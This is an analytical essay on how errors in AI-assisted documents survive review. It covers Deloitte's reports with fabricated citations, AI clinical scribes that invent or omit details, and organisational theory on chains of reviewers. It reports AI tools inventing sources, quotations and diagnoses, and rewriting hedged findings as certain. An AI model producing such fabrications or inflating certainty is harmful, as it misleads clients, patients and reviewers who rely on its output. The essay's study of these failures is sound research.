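Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law. The client had agreed to one use of AI, analysing the system's computer code. At the end of the review, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for two "publishing related tasks". The team used them to shorten a summary of *Amato*, a court case against the government, and to complete and format the citations from its own source list and draft citations.

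Both tasks leave room for invention, even though they sound clerical. When a citation needs completing and not just formatting, a model may make up the missing details. Shortening a case summary also means rewriting statements about the law.

According to the letter, the team was trained to check AI output against its sources. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The letter does not give the number of errors corrected or missed, so readers cannot calculate the detection rate.

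A late edit like this can add errors to text that reviewers believe is finished. Even if a reviewer checked every citation in an earlier draft and was right to approve it, that approval would not cover the new version. People also tend to look for smaller problems when a document is nearly done. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of nine broken links and three problems with page numbers, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The invented books and articles that later embarrassed Deloitte had no links, so testing links would not have exposed them even if they were already in the draft.

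Retraction Watch (2026) describes a similar problem in a journal article about living with an ileostomy, a type of bowel surgery. The author, a psychologist named Atallah, kept her real sources in a reference manager but said that each refinement of the draft still added hallucinated ones. She blamed the published errors on submitting the wrong draft. This is her own account of her mistake, but if it is right, checking the references once is not enough. The false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn* were also added during an edit. Comparing the reference list before and after each edit would at least show which titles were new.

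### The reader who noticed

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, saw that the report credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he knew at once the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. On 22 August, seven weeks after delivery, the *Australian Financial Review* questioned Deloitte and the department.

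The same day, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about *Amato*. The report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, which have no such paragraphs, and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case. In late September Deloitte accepted that its summary of *Amato* also contained errors. Like the lawyers in *Lacey*, it had at first underestimated the extent of the errors.

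The department also checked the references itself. In its table for the final report, it marked 94 of the 140 entries as accurate and 46 as needing review. For about half of the 46, the checker could not find the source or concluded that it did not exist. Many of the others had slips, such as a misspelt name or the wrong year. Six of the 46 entries cite the same nonexistent book, attributed to Crawford.

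Even this line-by-line check was inconsistent. It flagged the wrong report number in three footnotes citing an ombudsman's report, but passed the same citation in two others. The table mainly records whether the sources exist and whether their details are right, so finding out whether they support Deloitte's sentences would take a separate check. The table also doesn't give an error rate for AI drafting, because it does not separate AI errors from human ones and the department made it only after outsiders had found false references.

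### Did the errors affect the findings?

The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. Its letter of 8 September, released separately (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), also disputed Deloitte's claim that it had told the department what caused the errors. The department wrote that Deloitte staff had apologised but never mentioned AI. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. CFO Dive reports that the department later confirmed the refund. The Finance Department told a Senate hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

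In an apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In its September letter, the firm had described a review carried out in line with its training and policies. Both statements could be true if the team did some checking but skipped a required step. The difference matters to other firms because a proper review that misses errors needs a different remedy from a skipped review.

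Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, and the department agreed that the substance stood. Rudge disagreed, arguing that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and undisclosed method, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). His argument seems too sweeping. If AI completed the citations after the analysis, the invented works cannot have shaped the conclusions.

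But if Deloitte could replace a source without changing the conclusion, the conclusion probably did not depend on that source. Rudge called the citations "tokens of legitimacy", and some of the corrections support him. Deloitte replaced a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams about social security with a real one by her about the structure of a federal information office, and added a paper by two other authors. It replaced all six citations of Crawford's nonexistent book with a single book chapter, without page numbers. Deloitte seems more likely to have searched for substitutes than to have recovered sources its team had used. The correction to a citation of Terry Carney is more reassuring, because the real article is on a similar subject and appeared in the journal issue originally cited.

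Rudge considered the invented quotation more serious than the false references, because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law. Deloitte's list of changes to the revised report includes a disclosure of the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved, but not of the AI tools behind the errors.

Deloitte Canada made a similar defence in November 2025 of a 526-page health workforce report for Newfoundland and Labrador. The news outlet *The Independent* had found that the report cited made-up papers, some under the names of real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The province had paid C$1,598,485 for the report (Entrepreneur, *This Government Paid Deloitte $1 Million for a Report*). Deloitte Canada replied that AI had supported only "a small number of research citations" and that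 correcting them would not change the findings. The defence is weaker here because *The Independent* found that the report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness.

### Errors in clinical notes before doctors approve them

The errors in the two Deloitte reports became known because someone complained, so these cases cannot show how common they are. Researchers have checked documents more systematically in medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, which draft the note for the patient's record from the audio of a consultation.

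*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines a pilot at the University of California, Davis in July and August 2024. The 31 volunteer doctors created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and evaluated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. The table counts ratings of 4 or 5 as serious.

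| Type of error | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination of something nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something from the visit recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that might lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem, while 19 (5.3%) contained at least one serious error. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

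These error rates are for drafts the doctors had not yet corrected and approved. They also depend on the doctors' memories, since nobody compared the drafts with a recording. A doctor who had forgotten part of the conversation would not have noticed that the draft left it out. Most of the doctors evaluated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, and the tool is now more than two years old.

Some errors involve real information that is out of date. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* classifies 19 hallucinations from a Japanese hospital. Twelve mostly presented old information, such as an earlier assessment score, as current, and the researchers rated five of those as major. Six were fabrications, such as an illness the patient did not have, and five of those were major. Because an old score does appear in the record, a checker has to look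 at its date as well.

Doctors in general practice report frequent errors too. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK users of these tools, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. The survey did not check any notes, so these figures cover only the errors doctors noticed.

### How many errors survive the doctor's review?

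The scribe's vendor also measured how much the doctors changed 960 of the California notes. They left 14.9% of these notes untouched, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. Two-thirds of the evaluated drafts had no reported errors, so all the untouched notes could have been correct, and the 14.9% figure doesn't show that doctors approved notes unread.

A heavily edited note can still be inaccurate. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details, but they also turned paragraphs into lists, moved information between sections and cut repetition. A doctor could rearrange half a note in this way and still leave an invented diagnosis in it.

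*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes closer to measuring which errors remain after review. The researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors then produced final notes from the draft containing the invention. Five removed the false procedures, and the least experienced doctor left them in.

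That is a detection rate of 83%, but it comes from a single error, and even for that error the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The doctors also left the omitted items out of 21 of 36 notes they wrote without AI. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details were not critical to safety. They may be right, but it is also possible for several doctors to overlook the same important detail.

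If 5.3% of the California doctors' 7,545 drafts contained one serious error each, and the doctors also caught five out of six of these errors, about 67 notes would have entered patients' records with a serious error. The real number could be much lower or higher, because the pilot did not check the final notes.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, relied on clinicians to audit randomly selected notes of their own. It argues that independent validation is difficult because the algorithms are proprietary. Obtaining recordings of visits and paying reviewers are probably bigger obstacles, since a reviewer can compare an approved note with a recording without understanding the algorithm.

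No published study or audit appears to have taken a random sample of approved AI-assisted notes from routine care and checked them against the consultations, so it is unknown how often errors in these notes get past review. In dentistry, the review *For the record* found no studies of AI-generated clinical notes, even drafts.

### An audit of products

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) contains some alarming figures about AI scribes. They come from a test by Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, which gave vendors recordings of two simulated consultations. Medical professionals then assessed the notes that each product generated. Of the 20 products whose vendors the agency approved:

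- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 9 made up information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

These are shares of products, so a product that recorded the wrong drug once counts among the 12. The result does not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. The test used only two simulated visits, so it is also weak evidence of error rates in ordinary practice. It may have made the products look better than they are, because vendors generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have run a recording several times before choosing a result.

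The errors counted for little in the approvals because accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points available, or about 4%, while having a presence in Ontario was worth 159. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still reach the 371 points needed for approval. The approved vendors scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. She recommended requiring this confirmation, which would give the province a record of who claimed to have checked a note, but not of how many errors they missed. Her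 office did not measure errors in real patients' notes, before or after doctors approved them.

### Institutions that cannot count their errors

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), it is hard to tell which clinical notes were drafted with AI. Staff can use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues and found that 79 were clinical. In a sample of clinical prompts, the most common uses were drafting notes and summarising care. But the VA did not label the resulting notes and had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for patient care.

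When AI-assisted notes are not labeled, an auditor cannot draw a random sample of them, and investigators cannot easily tell whether several incidents have the same cause. The VA Office of Inspector General had already warned in January 2026 that the health service lacked a formal process for reporting and tracking AI risks. Under these conditions, a low number of reported AI errors would not be evidence that the notes were accurate.

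VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility. The comparison is weak because a search engine does not draft a patient's record. The VA treated a dedicated AI scribe as high-impact, which meant it required testing and human oversight, although staff were using the chat tools for similar work. The head of the health service accepted the inspector general's recommendations on safeguards and monitoring, and accepted in principle another on the use and oversight of the tools.

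Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found a similar gap at accounting firms. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) covered the six largest firms and examined the automated tools their auditors use to assess risks and gather evidence, a broader category than AI drafting. The regulator found "no formal monitoring" of the tools' effect on audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). Scottish Financial News' *FRC* reports that the firms had mainly tracked how much people used the tools.

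KPMG's head of audit quality, Emily Jefferis, responded that assessing AI's impact on quality is "a subjective matter", though the firm monitors adoption closely. Judging a whole audit may well be subjective, but whether a figure in an audit file matches its source invoice can be checked objectively. The firms may have started to measure such errors since the review came out in June 2025, but no one seems to have published the share of errors in AI-assisted audit files that get past review.

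The main British evidence on social-work records comes from interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. It spoke to 39 social workers at 17 councils about tools that transcribe and summarise meetings. According to Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, many reported saving time, but the councils gave priority to efficiency when evaluating the tools, and there was no clear agreement about who was responsible for overseeing accuracy. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors. The institute's Imogen Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, warns that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. The interviews make that risk plausible, but they cannot show how many approved records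 contain an error.

There also appears to be no published audit of the escape rate for police reports drafted with AI. Cooke's inspectors checked one West Midlands Police report against its sources, but only because the report was already the subject of a national controversy.

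## What happens to evidence and doubt as a document moves up a hierarchy?

The chief constable who gave MPs two wrong explanations for an invented football match had only his staff's conclusions to rely on. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this general problem uncertainty absorption. It occurs when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence, then passes on the inference without the evidence.

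When someone passes on an inference without the evidence behind it, the next person can't judge whether the inference was sound and can only decide how far to trust the sender. March and Simon saw that this gives a lot of influence to whoever is closest to the evidence, because everyone above reasons from that person's version of the facts.

Suppose the assistant in the housing department had found a real evaluation of sprinklers. Fire injuries fell by a third in twelve blocks, but the evaluators warned that chance could explain the drop. The assistant writes that sprinklers "cut injuries by about a third in one small study". The manager shortens this to "cut injuries by a third", and the director tells the committee that sprinklers are known to work. Each change is small, and nobody meant to mislead.

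The evaluation in the original example did not exist, but the committee would have read much the same sentence if it had. Senior readers are used to seeing conclusions without their evidence, so a conclusion that never had any evidence doesn't stand out.

Uncertainty absorption is also useful, and March and Simon treated it as a normal part of running an organisation. A committee that handles forty memos a month can't read the studies behind all of them, and a director who forwarded everything would be no help. How much harm absorption does depends on whether someone lower down really examined the evidence and passed on their doubts along with the conclusion.

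### Losses at every rank

Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), compared a hierarchy to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs argued that officials also distort information out of self-interest, by reporting to their superiors what makes them look good and playing down the rest. Accidental distortion can go in any direction, so it may partly cancel out over many documents, but self-interested distortion doesn't cancel out because it mostly goes one way.

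Oliver Williamson made the idea mathematical in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms don't grow without limit. In his model, each level of staff carries out only part of what the level above intends, so those at the top lose more control with every extra level of management.

The same arithmetic applies to content moving up a hierarchy. If a fraction *a* of it survives each handoff, *a*^*k* survives *k* handoffs. If a memo goes through three handoffs between the assistant and the committee, and 80% of its caveats survive each one, about 51% reach the committee (0.8^3). With five handoffs, about 33% would.

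This simple version treats all content alike, which is probably its worst fault. Suppose each handoff preserves 95% of the claims but only 70% of the caveats. After three handoffs, 86% of the claims remain but only 34% of the caveats. A draft that began with one caveat per claim now has about two caveats for every five claims, even though nobody has added a word or strengthened a claim.

The formula also does not account for additions, such as the inflated number of Dutch officers in the West Midlands case, or for a later reader restoring something an earlier one removed.

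Another simplification is that *a* never changes. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) let the quality of communication between levels vary over time in a simulation based on Williamson's model. They conjecture that every hierarchy eventually loses control irreversibly. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so it is weak support for such a broad claim.

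### How much survives repeated AI rewriting?

Researchers can measure *a* fairly directly when an AI model does the rewriting. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and music notation. Each model made an edit, then reversed it in a fresh session. It might split a ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference counted as damage.

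After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. For GPT-5.4, the rate of loss fell over time. It preserved 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. At that rate, 56% would have survived ten round trips and 5% would have survived fifty, but 71.5% survived ten and about 59% survived fifty.

The damage was also uneven, which the average does not show. About 80% of it came from occasional round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points, while other round trips were nearly perfect. A manager who tried GPT-5.4 on one round trip would have had an 86% chance of seeing no drop that large, but by the tenth round trip, 55% of its runs had included at least one such drop. The stronger models mostly altered content rather than deleting it, so a damaged document would not necessarily look shorter or incomplete.

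The test used demanding edits on specialised files, with nobody checking between steps, so its percentages don't apply to an office memo. The models tested are also out of date. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on this test in 16 months, and newer ones probably do better.

A document can keep all its facts but lose the wording that marks some of them as uncertain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested this with 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased the sentences, rewrote the scientific ones as news or simplified the medical ones for patients. In one example, a radiologist had offered chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

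On average, the models changed how certain the text sounded in 30% to 49% of their rewrites. Most raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though two of the five did not do so consistently. Larger models did this too, and Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the scientific findings it rewrote as news.

Belem and colleagues then had the models paraphrase their own output, up to five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If every paraphrase had carried an independent 20% risk, the figure would have reached 67%, so the increases in certainty again built up more slowly than simple compounding predicts. With scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase, so for that kind of text, whether an AI rewrote it at all may matter more than how many times it did.

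Another AI model judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average view of 129 people better than a typical individual's did. But the people often disagreed with one another, so any single judgment is unreliable.

Human writers inflate certainty too. In the same test, 24% of news sentences that people had written about the scientific findings differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44% to 75% of the AI versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and other aims.

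Better instructions help somewhat. Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of news rewrites that changed that level from 64% to 42%. It also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. An institution that looked only at the average change would therefore think it had solved the problem, even though about two in five rewrites still misstated the strength of the evidence.

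An AI model setting that helps preserve facts may also make them sound too firm. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed text through repeated AI translations and found that distortion built up, but could be reduced by restrictive prompts and by controlling the model's "temperature", which sets how random its word choices are. However, Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness altogether made changes in certainty more common.

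### Two approvals of one summary

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz asked how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of the people in it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in a journal in 1986) compared two structures. In a hierarchy, a proposal needs approval from both a lower and an upper bureau. In what they called a polyarchy, either of two independent units can approve it.

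Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer approves a particular proposal. If both reviewers are equally good and their errors are independent, the chances of acceptance are:

- Hierarchy: *p* × *p* = *p*²
- Polyarchy: *p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p* − *p*²

The second formula is the chance that the first unit approves, plus the chance that it refuses and the second approves. The polyarchy accepts more proposals than the hierarchy, both good and bad, unless reviewers approve everything or nothing.

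Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones.

| Structure | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% |

With 50 good and 50 bad proposals, the hierarchy accepts 40.5 good ones and 2 bad ones on average. The polyarchy accepts 49.5 good ones and 18 bad ones. If a good proposal gains as much as a bad one loses, the hierarchy's net gain is larger, at 38.5 compared with 31.5. The polyarchy would have the larger net gain if reviewers were more likely to reject a good proposal than to accept a bad one.

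*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that Felipe Csaszar tested the model's predictions on mutual funds in 2012. His results supported the model, as requiring more managers to agree led to fewer bad stock picks and more missed good ones. But a second fund manager can look up a company's accounts, while the director who receives the housing memo may have nothing to check it against.

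In the model, the lower bureau also passes up only a verdict, which is an extreme form of uncertainty absorption. The hierarchy still works because the upper bureau then examines the project itself. Sah and Stiglitz assume that the random errors in the two examinations are independent. That assumption fails when the upper level reads only the lower level's summary. If the assistant has mistaken an invented evaluation for a real one, the summary the director reads will contain the same mistake.

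The chance of accepting a bad proposal is then *p* × *q*, where *q* is the chance that the second reviewer approves a bad proposal that the first has approved. If the two reviewers examine the proposal independently, *q* is 20% and the hierarchy accepts 4% of bad proposals. If the summary makes every approved proposal look sound, *q* is 100% and the hierarchy accepts 20%, the same as one reviewer working alone. In practice *q* is usually between the two, because a director may spot a contradiction or know something the assistant didn't.

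Later models often kept the assumption that reviewers' errors are independent. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that Christensen and Knudsen also made it when they studied the many structures between a hierarchy and a polyarchy. Reviewers who all see the evidence can still make the same mistakes for other reasons.

A less well-known result in Sah and Stiglitz's paper is that when reviewers can choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy set a lower standard than those in a polyarchy. This is rational, since the lower reviewer knows that someone will check the decision and the upper reviewer knows that someone already has. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an associate and two partners relied on one another in roughly this way. If the second reviewer only reads the first reviewer's summary, the institution may do worse than it would with a single reviewer who knew that nobody else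 would look.

### Polished work with little behind it

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* popularised the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. BetterUp, which sells coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in September 2025. Of those surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of all the work they received. More than half admitted sending it at least sometimes.

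According to Fortune (2025), just under half of low-quality AI-generated work passed between colleagues of the same rank, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them.

Workers in the survey estimated that each incident took nearly two hours to deal with, and the researchers put the cost at $186 a month per affected employee. But AB magazine reports that each incident took only about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, about $32 of it is due to AI.

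The survey covers only the workslop that recipients noticed, which is a bigger limitation for evidence about review chains. Like a correction log, it misses whatever they accepted as good work. It also didn't ask whether the documents contained false statements.

The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55% had passed off AI material as their own. This concealment undermines the one judgment March and Simon thought a recipient could still make, which is how far to trust the source. A manager who trusts an assistant's reading of the evidence may unknowingly be trusting a chatbot's.

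*The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes a worker who edits AI-written reports and considers adding a grammatical error so that colleagues know a human was involved. It also describes how AI note-takers can encourage people to skip meetings. Fewer people can then dispute the AI's account of the meeting, and that account becomes the record others rely on. In this case the AI removes the uncertainty at the first step, before any employee has written anything.

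Most employees seem to think the sender should check AI-assisted work. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed 1,534 Microsoft workers and asked what was good or bad practice when a colleague used AI on work that reached them. Of those who answered that question, 63.6% expected the sender to read and verify the work first, and 18.9% complained that AI had shifted work to the recipient.

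Only 4.8% of respondents said that senders should explain what they had checked and what remained unresolved. The question was open-ended, so many others might have agreed if asked directly. Still, the result suggests that people think first about whether a colleague checked the work and much less about hearing what doubts remain. A sender can read a memo carefully, find one claim they can't confirm, and meet most respondents' standard without telling the next reader which claim it was.

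### How a hierarchy can put evidence back

A document can also improve on its way up. Sah and Stiglitz observed that organisations often judge a project first on technical grounds, then financial and finally strategic. Each level may know things that the level below does not. The housing director may remember that another county's sprinkler scheme failed, and a finance officer may notice that the costs don't add up.

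The court cases showed that such knowledge helps much less in catching a plausible invented source. Specialisation may make this worse, because the financial reviewer has good reason to leave the technical facts to the technical reviewer.

Downs also thought officials could counter distortion. A superior can seek the same information from several subordinates whose duties overlap, consult people outside the organisation, discount reports from officials with an obvious interest, or bypass the middle ranks and ask the person who did the work. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated some related arrangements in organisations with 3 to 11 levels, including mentoring and a second chain of authority alongside the first. Like the more pessimistic simulation by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, it can show how such arrangements might work but not how often they work in real organisations.

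A rival channel of information helps most when it leads back to the original evidence, as when *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about the West Midlands report. A second summary of the same report would have helped little. The Government Accountability Office's indexing similarly lets readers late in the process check the evidence behind the summaries.

A quicter way to check a summary is to ask the person who wrote the original, who is often best placed to notice that "may" has become "is". Such requests are irritating, though, and one Microsoft employee in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey complained that it was bad practice for a colleague to summarise a document with AI and then ask its writer whether the summary was correct.

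It is unclear how well any of this works with AI-assisted documents. The rewriting experiments had no human reviewers, and the surveys did not follow documents from one person to the next. No published study seems to have planted caveats in AI-assisted drafts, sent the drafts up through a real organisation and counted how many caveats reached the final reader.

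## Why does adding reviewers catch fewer errors than expected?

After a false statement embarrasses an institution, the obvious remedy is to have one more person read each document. This would work very well if reviewers missed errors independently, because the share that escaped all of them would be the product of their miss rates. If each reviewer missed 40% of errors, three together would miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, and a fourth would bring that down to 2.6%.

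Reviewers in a chain rarely catch errors independently, because an error that one reviewer has missed is usually harder than average for the next one to find.

### Errors that every reader misses

Suppose that 30% of errors can be found only by opening the cited source, like the invented evaluation in the housing memo, and that none of the three reviewers opens it. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all errors, so their individual records are the same as before. But out of every 100 errors, the 60 that a reviewer catches must now come from the 70 that can be found without opening the source. Each reviewer therefore catches 60/70, or 85.7%, of those errors and none of the other 30.

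- Visible errors that escape: 70% × (1 − 0.857)³ ≈ 0.2%
- Invisible errors that escape: 30% × 1³ = 30%
- Total: about 30.2%

In general, if a share *s* of errors is invisible and each of *n* reviewers catches a share *d* of all errors, the share that escapes is *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*/(1 − *s*))^*n*. In this example, the second reviewer cuts the escaped share from 40% to 31.4% and the third cuts it to 30.2%, but no number of reviewers could get it below 30%.

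Changing what one reviewer does helps much more. If one of the three reviewers opens every source, and so catches 60% of both visible and invisible errors, about 12.6% of errors get past all three.

AI reviewers also miss some kinds of errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one AI reviewer caught none of the errors planted in financial briefs when it didn't look anything up. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI system missed were all omissions.

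### Reviewers who count on one another

Reviewers may also relax because they count on one another, as the lawyers in *Lacey* did. If three reviewers each catch 26% of errors, 40.5% (0.74³) get past all three, even if their misses are independent. One careful reader who catches 60% would do about as well, and would do better than the three if they relaxed any further.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned that backups can fail together from a common cause, that people shirk when they expect others to do the work, and that an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. The last danger remains even if every reviewer works hard. Suppose a department's drafts contain 1,000 errors a year and its one reviewer misses 400. It adds two more reviewers, expects only 6.4% of errors to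 escape, and feels safe enough to triple its output. It now expects 192 of 3,000 errors to escape. If 30% of errors are invisible to all three reviewers, about 906 will.

Hospitals have studied double checking more closely than offices have. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Nurses nearly always did the double checks that hospital rules required, but rarely did them independently, according to the abstract on IVTeam. Many checks were "primed", meaning one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer. Primed checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with single checks, though a double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

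Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study reports that errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked voluntarily. This may be because a nurse who asks for a check wants an answer. But nobody assigned these checks at random, so nurses may have done them on quieter shifts.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medications with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, a 29% drop. If the second nurse had worked independently and caught 60% of the errors the first one missed, the rate would have fallen to about 1.2.

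Under pressure, a double check can fail completely. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error and didn't notice it. In the others, they apparently never checked that step. People also skip steps in calmer settings. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps.

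A second check may still help if it is truly independent. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double checks beat single ones, but most of the studies reviewed had not defined or measured independence. *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) describes a data-entry experiment that suggests how much independence can matter. The experiment randomly assigned 195 students to type in data once, type it once and check it by eye, or type it twice and resolve the mismatches. Checking by eye was not significantly better than typing once, and it left about 30 times as many errors as typing twice. The second typing works because it starts from the original sheet, not the first version.

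### What machines do to human attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Psychologists studied it in simulated cockpits long before chatbots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students a monitoring aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable, visible instruments contradicted it.

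The same researchers, with Rosenblatt, then tested whether a second person helps. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what the automated aid missed and to follow its bad advice. This is probably the most direct experimental evidence against simply adding a reviewer, though responding to a cockpit alarm is very different from reviewing a memo.

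Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept an AI's errors, but it does not fully protect them. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to rate mammograms that came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, figures that *The Institutional Window* (2026) also cites. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

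Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They caught about 84% in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second, after which the rate fell only slightly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that steady reliability had a larger effect. Their participants flew a simulator while an automated system watched the engines. Those whose system was consistently reliable, or consistently mediocre, detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% when its reliability kept changing. The difference appeared only when people had other tasks besides monitoring, as a director who reads memos between meetings does.

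### Can a better drafter make its reviewers worse?

People are also more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), whose work Naito applies to AI review, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures and varied how often a tool was present.

| Pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
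| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The last column follows from the other two. If reading memos works the same way, a more accurate AI drafter will lower its reviewers' detection rate, because they will find errors so seldom that they stop looking hard. But far fewer errors would escape overall. If the error rate fell from 50% to 1%, errors would be 50 times rarer and escaped errors about 12 times rarer. The institution would lose some of the benefit of the better model, but it would have to produce about 12 times as many documents for as many errors to escape as before.

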